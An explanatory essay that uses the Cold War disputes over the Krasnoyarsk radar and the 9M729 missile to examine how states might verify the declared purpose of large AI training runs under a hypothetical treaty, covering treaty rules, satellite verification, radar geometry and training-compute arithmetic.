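# The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile as models for disputes over the purpose of AI training

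## Two arms control disputes and the question they raise for AI

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a large Soviet radar in Siberia. The 9M729 is a Russian cruise missile, a winged, engine-powered missile, launched from the ground. Washington accused Moscow of breaking an arms control treaty with each, first raising the radar in 1983 and the missile in 2013. Both times, Moscow gave much the same answer, that the treaty allowed systems of this kind. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed, and not for warning of missile attack, which was not allowed at that site. Russian officials said the missile complied with the treaty's range limit.

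Both disputes raise the question of how to tell whether a treaty forbids an item when the permitted and forbidden versions look alike and the owner says it is the permitted one. A radar for tracking satellites and a radar for detecting warheads are both big buildings with an antenna on one side. A cruise missile that can fly 400 kilometres may have the same outline as one that can fly 2,000. States that agreed to limit the training of AI models according to the models' purpose would face the same question. In such a case, the declared purpose, meaning what a state says a facility, weapon or training run is for, would itself be in doubt.

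*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes how differently the two disputes ended. The Soviet Union conceded in 1989 that the radar was a violation and agreed to dismantle it. Russia conceded nothing about the missile, the United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

### The two treaties

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited defences against long-range ballistic missiles, which carry nuclear warheads between continents. Each side promised not to defend its whole national territory and not to provide "a base" for such a defence. The U.S. Department of State (1972), in its letter sending the treaty to President Nixon, gave radars as an example of what could form such a base. Each side could keep two defended sites with at most 100 interceptor missiles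 apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. The limits on defences were meant to discourage a build-up of offensive missiles. If one superpower could shoot down most incoming warheads, the other would build more missiles, and put more warheads on each, to be sure that enough got through. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress in June 1972 that the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", in a briefing quoted in Burr's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001). The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* adds that without a national defence, each side stayed open to retaliation and so had good reason not to strike first. The treaty outlived the Krasnoyarsk dispute by more than a decade. According to NTI, it ended in June 2002, after the United States withdrew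 to develop missile defences.

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and not to produce or flight-test new ones. Missiles on ships and aircraft stayed legal. The treaty's stated aims were strategic stability and a lower risk of war (Reagan Library, 1987), but the immediate problem was in Europe. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing older missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile, accurate and easy to hide, carried three warheads and could reach Western Europe. In 1979 NATO offered talks and planned to base 572 American missiles in Western Europe if the talks failed to remove the need, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* (1987). By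 May 1991 the two sides had eliminated 2,692 missiles under the treaty.

The treaties required very different sacrifices. Podvig and Woolf point out that both governments already doubted missile defence before they signed the ABM Treaty, because it was expensive and worked poorly. The INF Treaty made them scrap weapons they had only recently deployed. A country gains little by breaching a treaty that barely constrains it, though the breach can still do plenty of political damage.

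### Who checked and who decided

Both treaties provided for each side to watch the other by "national technical means", meaning its own satellites and other remote sensors. They also barred each side from interfering with the other's sensors (the State Department's example was a satellite in orbit) or using deliberate concealment to defeat them.

The INF Treaty added inspectors on the ground. Each party had a yearly quota of inspections, which fell in steps from 20 to 10, and could permanently monitor the gates of one missile plant in the other country. These rights ended in May 2001. When American officials raised the 9M729 twelve years later, they had no treaty right to inspect it.

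According to Podvig and Woolf, negotiators wanted to notice a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. They did not expect monitoring to catch everything, and Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate that the INF measures gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence". A satellite photograph shows where a radar stands, which way it faces and roughly how big it is, but not what the builders wanted the radar for or how much fuel fits inside a missile.

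Each treaty set up a consultative commission for such doubts, where the parties discussed compliance without a third party to decide. The ABM Treaty had the Standing Consultative Commission, which Robert Buchheim, then the American commissioner, described in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy, secretaries and whatever advisers it chose. The proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed otherwise, which Buchheim thought made the exchanges more candid. When American intelligence found that something questionable might have happened, officials studied the finding and then raised it with the Soviet side. The Soviet side could supply information in reply, but the treaty made this voluntary, and the commission had no power to impose sanctions, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation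 (2017) notes. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission had a slightly stronger mandate on paper, to "resolve" questions of compliance rather than "consider" them. Either party could call a meeting, but the two delegations still had to agree to resolve anything.

American officials once suspected that the Soviet Union was building new missile silos, which a companion agreement to the ABM Treaty prohibited. Soviet delegates replied that the structures were command centres, and the dispute ended after parts of the structures lay in the open where American satellites could see them.

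Podvig and Woolf describe a case under START, a later treaty on long-range missiles, which barred the parties from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared the result a new type, the RS-24. The two missiles were essentially identical, so inspectors needed a way to tell them apart, and the START commission settled on a red-painted box attached to the front of the RS-24's container. The United States apparently made a political decision not to contest whether the RS-24 differed enough to count as a new type. A permitted and a forbidden missile could therefore be nearly identical without causing a dispute, provided that neither side wanted one.

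Neither treaty provided for a judge to settle disputes. Each government weighed the evidence and reached its own finding, which Podvig and Woolf describe as almost always a matter of judgement and sometimes of politics. If Washington found a violation, Moscow did not have to accept the finding. As a last resort, both treaties let a party withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the party made that decision alone.

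### Rules about purpose, characteristics, and place or date

How hard a dispute is to settle depends a good deal on what the rule asks. The two treaties contain rules of three kinds.

- Purpose: the ABM parties agreed to build no radar of a certain type above a certain size, except for uses such as tracking objects in space.
- A measurable characteristic: the INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with a range capability of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.
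- Place or date: the ABM Treaty confined new early-warning radars, which detect incoming missiles, to the edge of the country, facing outward, and left existing ones alone.

A rule about place or date is the easiest to check from orbit, since a map and a few dated photographs are usually enough. A rule about a measurable characteristic can be checked only as well as the characteristic can be measured. For instance, a cruise missile's range capability is the distance it counts as able to fly under the treaty's definition, regardless of how far its owner tested it, and nobody can determine that from a photograph. A rule about purpose is the hardest to check, because purpose is not a property of the object and an outsider has to infer it from the object's design, its site and how the owner uses it. Some objects also serve two purposes equally well.

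The ABM Treaty's drafters knew that a sufficiently powerful radar of the relevant type would have an "inherent capacity" for missile defence even if its owner built it for air traffic control, as the State Department letter of 1972 explains. The parties therefore limited a quantity that an engineer could calculate, average transmitted power multiplied by antenna area. But they exempted radars used for space tracking. This was a permitted-use exception, a clause that allows an otherwise forbidden item if it serves a named purpose, and it brought back the uncertainty that the numerical limit had removed.

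In practice, a rule can also combine purpose with observable facts. The rule about the edge of the country applies only to early-warning radars, so an inspector must establish what a radar is for as well as where it is. The INF Treaty also had a purpose clause, for ballistic missiles that a party had developed and tested "solely" to intercept objects above the earth's surface. That clause was somewhat easier to police than a bare statement of intent, because other states can watch tests.

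### What a training run is

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to what a user types. A training run is the computation that sets these weights from data. In the basic version, a computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with what actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages may reward the model for solving problems instead, but the product is still a set of weights, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can copy and run the model.

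Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single additions or multiplications). A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of weights and D the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments of data would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand specialised chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 52 days over it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are concerned with work on about this scale: they define large-scale use of AI compute as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months.

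The formula does not depend on what the model is for. The same 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations could produce a model for drug research, a model for breaking into computer networks, or quite possibly one model that is good at both. A ceiling on the number of operations, one of the rules Baker and colleagues mention, would be a rule about a measurable characteristic. They caution that even a well-verified ceiling may not address the danger that worried people. A rule about the model's use would address that danger more directly, but it would be a rule about purpose and would bring the difficulties of such rules.

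As of December 2026 no international agreement limits training runs, so the AI counterpart of the two disputes is hypothetical. In it, a state declares a very large training run and says that it is for a permitted use, but a rival does not believe it. Baker and colleagues split the checking of an AI agreement into two tasks: confirming that the declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. The radar and the missile bear mostly on the first task, because finding them was the smaller part of the problem and the long argument was over what they were.

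## What the Krasnoyarsk radar's design showed about its purpose

Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty was one of two passages that decided whether the Soviet Union could lawfully put a large radar in the middle of Siberia. In it, each side promised to deploy no new early-warning radars "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward" (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). Michael Krepon, an American arms control analyst, explains the reasoning in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). Battle-management radars, unlike early-warning radars, track incoming warheads and guide interceptors to them. With warning radars at the edge of each country and few battle-management radars inside it, each superpower could see that the other accepted its own vulnerability.

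The other passage was Agreed Statement F, one of seven statements that the heads of the two delegations initialled in May 1972. The full set appears in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Agreed Statement F dealt with large phased-array radars, which have fixed faces that each hold thousands of small transmitters. They steer their beams electronically, by shifting the timing of the signal from one transmitter to the next. John Pike and Jonathan Rich, in FAS's *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), put the usual field of view at about 60 degrees either side of straight ahead. They also explained that negotiators cared more about these radars than about interceptors because the radars take years to build, and a country that already had them could add interceptors quickly.

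Agreed Statement F therefore banned phased-array radars above a certain strength, with five exceptions. President Reagan's instructions to American negotiators, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *National Security Decision Directive 313* (1988), list them:

- missile-defence radars inside a permitted defended area
- missile-defence radars at an agreed test range
- early-warning radars on the edge of the country, facing outward
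- radars for tracking objects in outer space
- radars for use as national technical means of verification.

The drafters defined a radar's "potential" as its mean emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, and they set the limit at three million. They took the figure from the smaller of two missile-defence radars that the treaty allowed at a defended missile field.

Three million sounds like a lot, but a big antenna gets there on very little power. The Krasnoyarsk radar belonged to a family that the Soviet military called Daryal. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, gives the transmitter face of that family as 30 by 40 metres, which is 1,200 square metres. The power at which such a face reaches the limit is

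3,000,000 ÷ 1,200 = 2,500 watts

or about what an electric kettle draws. A radar meant to find objects thousands of kilometres away needs far more, and FAS judged from the size of the buildings alone that Krasnoyarsk would be far over the limit.

The exemption for space-tracking radars had no upper limit on power, so the radar's power could not settle the dispute. If the radar was for tracking objects in space, as the Soviet Union said, it could lawfully have been ten times as powerful.

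Agreed Statement F did help the United States in another way. It banned every large phased-array radar except for five permitted uses, so American officials did not have to prove what the Krasnoyarsk radar was for, only that it was for none of those uses. The radar's location ruled out three of them, since it was not in a defended area, at a test range or anywhere near the edge of the country. The other two, space tracking and verification, depended only on the radar's purpose, not on where it stood or which way it faced.

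### The Soviet account

An American satellite found the radar in July 1983, near the village of Abalakovo, north of the city of Krasnoyarsk, when construction was already well advanced. The National Photographic Interpretation Center, which studied satellite photographs for the American government, compared the radar with similar sites and estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years before the discovery (*Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR*, 1984). Cloud and long northern nights had delayed the discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site* (March 1985).

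The American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, General Richard Ellis, raised the matter with his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, in Geneva that same year. Ellis said the radar broke the rule against early-warning radars away from the border and asked the Soviet Union to stop building until the two sides had settled the question. Starodubov refused and called the charge "groundless". Such exchanges were confidential, but the Washington Times obtained a classified 1984 American report describing this one, and Gertz (1985) published the substance in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*.

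Starodubov also said that the radar would track objects in outer space. He said it would follow the flights and landings of manned Soviet spacecraft launched from Tyuratam and Plesetsk, and would be used to check that both sides were keeping their obligations in space. He was therefore invoking both of the exceptions that depended on a radar's purpose. According to FAS, Soviet officials reportedly added that the radar's function would be clear once they had finished it.

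The detail about watching cosmonauts land helped the American side because it could be checked against the radar's geometry. A bare statement that the radar was for space tracking would have been hard to dispute, since any radar of this size can track some satellites.

### What the radar could see

The radar stood about 760 kilometres north of the nearest border, according to the National Photographic Interpretation Center, and faced a bearing of 40 degrees, roughly north-east. Soviet territory extended another 4,600 kilometres in that direction. The radar plainly failed both of Article VI(b)'s conditions for early-warning radars. But Soviet officials did not claim that it was an early-warning radar, and a radar for tracking satellites could stand anywhere and face any direction. The site and the bearing were evidence against the Soviet account only because of what they prevented the radar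 from detecting.

The radar covered 60 degrees either side of its bearing, an arc from a little west of north round to a little south of east. The launch sites at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, and Plesetsk, in northern Russia, are both well to the west of Krasnoyarsk. (Gertz's article mistakenly puts them to the east.) Soviet crews landed in Kazakhstan, to the south-west. Spacecraft going up to orbit or returning were therefore behind the radar or to one side of it. Ellis told Starodubov that it could monitor neither the entry into orbit nor the landing, and that the American side saw "no practical application" for it in future manned programmes.

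The curve of the earth limited the radar further. Leaving aside the slight bending of radio waves in the air, an object at a distance *d* along the ground rises above a radar's horizon only if its height is at least

h = R × (1 / cos(d/R) − 1)

where R is the earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and d/R is an angle in radians. At 2,000 kilometres the object must be about 330 kilometres up. At 4,600 kilometres, the distance to the north-eastern border, it must be about 2,100 kilometres up. A spacecraft orbiting at 300 kilometres is thus visible only when it comes within about 1,900 kilometres and inside the radar's arc.

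FAS estimated, by comparison with American radars, that Krasnoyarsk could track fewer than one in ten of the satellites then in orbit, and that the large radars at Moscow already covered those. American negotiators conceded that it might detect some satellites in medium and high orbits, though rarely, and said that other Soviet radars did the job better. They answered the claim about verification by saying that Krasnoyarsk could not track the first orbit of any satellite the United States launched from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, according to Foreign Relations of the United States.

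The face of a phased-array radar leans back, and a face that leans 20 degrees from the vertical points 20 degrees above the horizon. The National Photographic Interpretation Center measured the Krasnoyarsk radar's lean from photographs and compared it with that of other Soviet radars whose uses American analysts thought they knew.

| Soviet radar | Use, in the American assessment | Lean of the antenna faces |
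|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | early warning | 20° |
| Pechora, Lyaki and Sary-Shagan (same family) | early warning | 20° |
| Hen House (older type), early-warning version | early warning | 20° |
| Hen House, satellite-tracking version | satellite tracking | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, used together |
| Dog House and Cat House, near Moscow | battle management | 25° |
| Pushkino, near Moscow | guiding interceptors | 30° on each of four sides |

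The older early-warning radars leaned back 20 degrees, which let them follow warheads from the horizon up to about 65 degrees. This range suits missile warning because missiles first appear low and far away. Satellites cross the whole sky, so to track them Soviet engineers had used antennas at four different angles. Krasnoyarsk had an antenna only at the lowest of these angles.

Soviet officials replied that what mattered was the radar's "electrical axis", the direction in which its electronics centred the beam, and that this would differ from the direction its face pointed. This was physically sound, because a phased array can steer its beam without moving. But the antenna's useful area shrinks with the cosine of the angle between the beam and the direction the face points. To look straight up, Krasnoyarsk would have had to steer its beam 70 degrees from that direction, leaving only about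 a third of the area useful. Engineers can build a satellite tracker that way, but it is hard to see why they would choose to.

The table is much less help in telling early warning from missile defence. The battle-management radars near Moscow leaned only five degrees further back.

The Krasnoyarsk radar visibly resembled other Soviet radars, though the likeness is easy to overrate. Its receiver building was 95 metres long and would be 86 metres high when finished, the same dimensions as at Pechora, Lyaki and Sary-Shagan. Its transmitter was 37 metres high, the same as at Sary-Shagan but about a third lower than those at Pechora and Lyaki. The Soviet side had itself described radars of this kind as early-warning radars, which made it awkward to claim that Krasnoyarsk was for something else.

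Yet early-warning radars and space-tracking radars are closely related. FAS pointed out that radars built to watch for missiles do most satellite tracking as a secondary task, and Podvig shows that the first Soviet early-warning radars were modified space-surveillance radars. He lists the Dnestr as a space-surveillance radar and its successor, the Dnestr-M, as an early-warning radar, and both had two faces of 200 by 20 metres covering 30 degrees each. A 1972 Soviet industry plan gave the new early-warning radars space surveillance as a second role. Because the Krasnoyarsk radar would have tracked some satellites, Krepon's article for Arms Control Wonk describes the Soviet story as "not entirely false".

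The last American argument was that Krasnoyarsk filled a gap in Soviet radar coverage. In 1986 the Pentagon's annual *Soviet Military Power* described a network of six new large phased-array radars. Five duplicated or supplemented the coverage of the old Hen House radars, and Krasnoyarsk, facing north-east, closed the last gap. The CIA evidently agreed, since it subtitled its 1986 paper *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* "Closing the Final Gap in Coverage for Ballistic Missile". It would be quite a coincidence for a satellite-tracking radar to face the only unguarded approach for missiles.

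The radar's likeness to known early-warning radars, the gap in coverage it filled and the tilt of its antenna all made early warning the more likely purpose, but they did not rule out space tracking. The geometry of launches and landings was stronger evidence against the Soviet explanation, because Starodubov had named particular tasks that the radar could not do. By February 1985 the Reagan administration had moved from calling the radar "almost certainly" a violation to calling it a violation outright.

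### What Americans thought it was for

Analysts agreed that the radar was not for tracking satellites but disagreed about what it was for. The photographic analysts had concluded by January 1984 that it was for early warning, largely by comparing it with similar radars. The classified report that Gertz described ruled out early warning. By the report's calculations, a radar on the north-eastern border would have given about six minutes' more notice of incoming missiles. A warhead moving at 7 kilometres a second covers some 2,500 kilometres in that time. Losing six minutes is serious when an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive.

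The report seemed inconsistent with the American position in Geneva. Ellis had accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule on early-warning radars, partly by citing the Krasnoyarsk radar's resemblance to such radars and the gap in their coverage.

Most of those who rejected the early-warning explanation thought the radar was meant for missile defence. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, argued that radars like this one formed "the foundation" of any defence of a country's whole territory. The Los Angeles Times reported that the radar could become the "battle manager" of a nationwide network, directing interceptors across much of Soviet Asia. Its position near several fields of long-range missiles seemed to fit this explanation, because a missile defence would be meant to protect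 those weapons.

Twenty senators made the same case to Reagan in 1988, in a letter attached to Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. They cited the nearby missile fields, the six minutes of lost warning and the radar's power, which they said was ten times that of each radar in a national missile defence the United States had planned in 1969. They wrote that the lost minutes "strongly suggest" battle management, because they assumed a government would give up so much warning only for something it valued more.

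The CIA was doubtful. In 1984 it produced a classified assessment which concluded that this was not a missile-defence radar, according to Kaplan (1985), in *Radar site in Siberia most critical pact breach*. Its analysts gave three reasons:

- The radar pointed the wrong way to track American intercontinental missiles.
- It had one face, where other Soviet missile-defence radars had four.
- It would work at a frequency that nuclear explosions disrupt.

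A nuclear explosion at high altitude fills the surrounding air with charged particles, which absorb and bend radio waves, especially long, low-frequency ones. Podvig gives the wavelength of the Daryal family as 1.5 to 2 metres, against about a tenth of a metre for the older missile-defence radars around Moscow. Interference from explosions matters less for a warning radar, which has done most of its work before the first one, than for a radar that guides interceptors, which has to keep working through them. Some of those explosions may come from its own side's interceptors, if they carry nuclear warheads.

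Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, was more guarded in public. He told Congress that analysts disagreed about how suitable such radars were for battle management, and that a defence relying on a few large, fixed and vulnerable installations might not be worth having. His colleague Lawrence Gershwin said that data from the radar could "feed" a missile-defence system by passing tracks to other radars, but this did not mean the Soviet Union intended to build a national one. Gordon treats this as a dispute within the administration about the radar's military use, and nobody in it doubted that the radar broke the treaty.

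The radar was illegal whether the CIA or the Pentagon was right about its purpose, because the treaty prohibited both early-warning and battle-management radars inland. But its purpose affected how worried the United States ought to be. A badly placed early-warning radar would have left American missiles as able to reach their targets as before, while the first piece of a national missile defence would have threatened the bargain on which the treaty rested.

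The one reading on which the radar might have been lawful came from outside the government. Pike and Rich, writing for FAS in March 1984, reached it by ruling out other purposes. They thought the radar was so badly placed for early warning that "late warning radar" would be a better name. It was more than 5,000 kilometres from the Bering Sea, and missiles fired from submarines there at targets in eastern Siberia would stay below its horizon for their entire flight. Komsomolsk-on-Amur, in the far east, or the Arctic port of Tiksi would have been a better site.

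They also rejected missile defence, for reasons similar to the CIA's, and noted that few places in the Soviet Union were far from something worth defending. Satellite tracking alone seemed a poor use of such a large radar. That left a fourth possibility, that the radar was meant to guide weapons against satellites.

Pike and Rich argued that the radar was meant to guide anti-satellite weapons. Soviet anti-satellite weapons took up to three hours to manoeuvre into the orbit of their target, which gave the United States time to move the satellite or shoot back. A weapon that flew almost directly up at a satellite passing over Soviet territory might need only 30 minutes, and Krasnoyarsk was well placed to guide one launched from Tyuratam. This purpose would also have made the Soviet account technically true. The treaty exempted radars for tracking objects in space, whatever the reason for tracking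 them, so a radar that tracked satellites in order to destroy them would have qualified. If Pike and Rich had been right, the American charge would probably have failed.

### Why it stood in Siberia

Soviet sources have since shown that the radar was for early warning and that it was built inland because that was cheaper.

In September 1979, according to Podvig, the Soviet government approved the next stage of its early-warning network, including a new Daryal-family radar at Yeniseysk, the town near Abalakovo that gives the site its Russian name. Krepon's article for Arms Control Wonk explains the choice of site using *The Big Five* (1995), by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two Soviet experts who had worked on arms control negotiations. To cover the north-east lawfully, the radar would have had to go somewhere like Norilsk, in the far north, where builders would have faced brutal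 weather and had no infrastructure. After long internal argument, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff secured the choice of Krasnoyarsk. "The economic rationale proved the determining factor", Savel'yev and Detinov wrote, and nobody involved foresaw the political trouble that would follow.

Their account is a recollection published after the Soviet Union collapsed, and insiders have reasons to present an old decision as merely a way to save money. But their main point is supported by a reference note from 24 December 1986, which George Washington University has published in translation. Vitaly Katayev, an official on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in the note that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced into the country to cover missiles coming from the north-east. He added that Soviet officials had given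 the Americans numerous explanations about monitoring space, which the Americans disputed.

Katayev was writing for colleagues and had no obvious reason to admit a breach that had not happened. But in July 1988, a year and a half after his note, the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, Viktor Karpov, was still telling reporters that the station's purpose was to track "space objects", as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. The government gave up that claim in 1989.

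In December 2017, fifteen years after the ABM Treaty ended, a new Russian early-warning radar began combat duty at Yeniseysk, in the same district as the Krasnoyarsk radar. Russian planners had again chosen an inland site, this time with no treaty to evade.

The six lost minutes of warning were real, but the inference from them was wrong. The classified report, the senators, and Pike and Rich all argued that a government that wanted warning would have built the radar where it got the most warning. This treats the choice of site as purely military. Soviet planners also had to work within a budget and avoid a great deal of frozen ground, and a railway already ran close to Abalakovo. They may not have valued the extra minutes very highly either. Podvig argues that in practice the Soviet military wanted a network that would detect a massive attack, and never required it to cover every direction.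 In his account, the only American missiles that could exploit the north-eastern gap were on Trident submarines in the Pacific, and they could not have destroyed Soviet forces in a surprise first strike. A warhead fired at Moscow from those waters would still have crossed the radar's field of view with thousands of kilometres left to fly.

Intelligence officials gave Kaplan the right explanation in May 1985. They said the radar was most likely for early warning of Trident missiles, and that its builders had probably put it inland because the tundra nearer the coast would have made it very hard to maintain. Pike and Rich had dismissed this explanation a year earlier, arguing that icebreakers already supplied Tiksi and that Soviet engineers knew how to build in the Arctic. Both points were true, but they showed only that a northern site was possible, and Moscow's concern was the cost. An American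 arms control specialist came closer when he remarked in the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet Union could have complied "at somewhat higher cost". He took this as a sign of how little the treaty mattered in Moscow, which seems about right.

The radar's design was stronger evidence against the Soviet claim that it was for tracking satellites than against an early-warning purpose. Both arguments assume a sensible builder, but the radar suited satellite tracking much worse. It would have been useful for early warning even though its warning would have come late in one direction. As a satellite tracker, it would have missed most satellites, and it could not have seen the launches and landings that Starodubov said it was for. Geometry is enough to show that a machine cannot do what its owner claims, without the knowledge of his budget and priorities needed to argue that he would have built it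 differently.

In September 1988, Edward Ifft, an American diplomat in Geneva, complained in a cable that better drafting in 1972 might have left less room for the Soviet cover story that the radar tracked objects in space (Ifft (1988), *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*). A Soviet official, Yuri Roslyakov, had just told him that the radar was a "stupid mistake" and that the people responsible were dead. Ifft wrote that the cover story was possible because the two sides had never agreed on criteria for telling a space-tracking radar from a missile-defence radar. He wanted Washington to accept a Soviet suggestion to work out such criteria.

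Reagan's instructions for that summer's talks were more pessimistic about criteria. If the Soviet side proposed sorting radars by their measurable features, the delegation was to reply that features visible from satellites gave "only ambiguous conclusions" about which radars were for missile defence and which for early warning, according to Foreign Relations of the United States. Ifft was drawing a different and probably easier distinction, between radars that track satellites and the other two types. The lean of the antenna and the share of the sky it covers separate these fairly well, and a satellite can photograph the lean before the radar starts operating.

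## How the Krasnoyarsk dispute was settled

By 1987 American and Soviet officials had argued about the radar for four years, and the Soviet government let some Americans see it. That September three Democratic congressmen, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, spent four hours at the site with four congressional staff members and two scientists. They were the first Westerners to go there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say*. The group included Anthony Battista, an electronics expert from the House Armed Services Committee, and Thomas Cochran, a nuclear physicist. Cochran was chief scientist of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental and arms control group whose contacts with Soviet scientists had led to the trip.

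Their hosts gave them wide but not unlimited access. The visitors saw several floors of the receiver building and two floors of the transmitter building, took about 1,000 photographs, shot more than two hours of videotape, and took home samples of the concrete. The concrete was relevant because a radar meant to guide interceptors through nuclear explosions would need thick reinforced walls. The visitors found no sign of such hardening, and they found cheap materials and construction that Downey said would be "condemned" in the United States. They judged that the radar was at least two years from completion and would probably never be usable for missile defence.

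The delegation also announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", yet it pointed out that the radar's location and orientation conflicted with the treaty's requirements, according to Podvig and Woolf. The two statements are compatible if "deploy", the verb in Article VI(b), means more than "build". In September 1987 the site near Krasnoyarsk had two large, nearly empty buildings. An empty building is arguably not a deployed radar, though completing the radar would have made it illegal. Soviet officials made a similar point when they complained in the Soviet delegation's *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988) that Washington wanted them to dismantle a radar station "which does not yet exist".

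Charles Redman, a spokesman for the Reagan administration's State Department, said that nothing in the delegation's findings altered the American conclusion and that only dismantling the radar would resolve the matter. He suspected a publicity exercise, since George Shultz, the secretary of state, was due to meet Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, the following week. A better reason to discount the findings was that the American legal case did not depend on whether the radar could manage a battle. The soft concrete was evidence that it could not, but an early-warning radar was just as illegal at that site. American officials also thought that construction itself was the problem, because the rule was meant to give each side years of notice, and a violation that began only when the radar was switched on would give none.

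The visit also weakened Moscow's case somewhat. The main Soviet defence was that the radar was for tracking satellites, but the delegation doubted it would be much use for that. According to Podvig and Woolf, Soviet officials also suggested a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have made the site lawful. But the visitors could not determine the radar's purpose from the visit, because most of the equipment that might have revealed it had not yet arrived.

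### The American radars at Thule and Fylingdales

Moscow had a counter-accusation, and it was a better one than its reception in Washington suggests. The United States was replacing its old early-warning radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in northern England, with large phased-array radars. The Soviet delegation set out the charge in 1988:

- The new radar at Thule was far above the limit of three million in Agreed Statement F.
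- American officials themselves said it was for early warning.
- The treaty allowed new early-warning radars of that strength only on the edge of a country's own territory, facing outward.
- Thule is not on the edge of American territory.

The charge applied equally to Fylingdales. It did not depend on inferring a hidden purpose, because the Soviet side believed the purpose the Americans had declared. Viktor Karpov, the Foreign Ministry's arms control chief, added that the two stations had five radars between them when the parties signed the treaty, and that none was a phased array. He said the United States could lawfully have built the new radars in Connecticut, but not in Greenland or England.

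The new radars were also of the same type as Pave Paws, a family of early-warning radars on American soil that Soviet officials had been objecting to since 1975. The officials argued that such radars were powerful enough for missile defence and, together with another radar at the Grand Forks base in North Dakota, could support a defence of the whole country. The Pentagon made much the same argument about Krasnoyarsk.

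Washington replied that Article VI(b) restricted only radars deployed "in the future", meaning after 1972, and that both stations were older than that. Reagan's instructions for the 1988 treaty review, in Foreign Relations of the United States, set out the full argument. The treaty protected the two sites for early warning, not just the radars that stood there in 1972, so replacing an old radar with a new one was not deployment. Neither side had proposed limiting the modernisation of existing early-warning radars, and an unstated ban would be rather odd when the treaty let the parties modernise even their missile-defence systems. The treaty's drafters had wanted to keep powerful radars out of each country's interior while preserving early warning, and the new radars were consistent with both aims. American delegates were also to accuse Moscow of inconsistency, because Soviet officials had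 claimed the right to replace their own worn-out early-warning radars with phased arrays.

The Soviet complaint about Thule was less inconsistent than it looks, because a new Soviet radar on the Soviet border, facing outward, complied with Article VI(b) whether or not there was a right to modernise, while Thule complied only if there was one. The American argument also needed a narrow meaning of "deploy" that excluded a new phased array at an old station, yet at Krasnoyarsk Washington applied the word to an unfinished building. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit, which seems fair. The American case was stronger on the danger than on the text. As Shultz pointed out, Thule and Fylingdales were both far from the United States, and so from anything American interceptors would defend.

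Shultz and Shevardnadze argued the point in Washington in September 1988, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Shevardnadze asked whether the Greenland radar was a phased array. Shultz said he could not describe it, and Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, said the question was irrelevant because the site was older than the treaty. Shevardnadze then proposed that Soviet experts visit Thule and drop the matter if they found no violation. Shultz answered that "what you see is not as important as what we say". He had a point, because both governments already knew what the United States was building at Thule and what it was for. A visit would not have helped them resolve their disagreement about what the treaty permitted.

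### Gomel

A smaller dispute concerned an electronics plant near Gomel, in Soviet Belarus. Soviet engineers had moved parts of two radars, which the Americans called Flat Twin and Pawn Shop, to the plant from the missile-defence test range at Sary-Shagan. Soviet officials said the parts were for a measuring ground where technicians would test and tune dish antennas for the civilian economy. In December 1987 American inspectors visited at Soviet invitation and "took a lot of pictures", according to a State Department spokeswoman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

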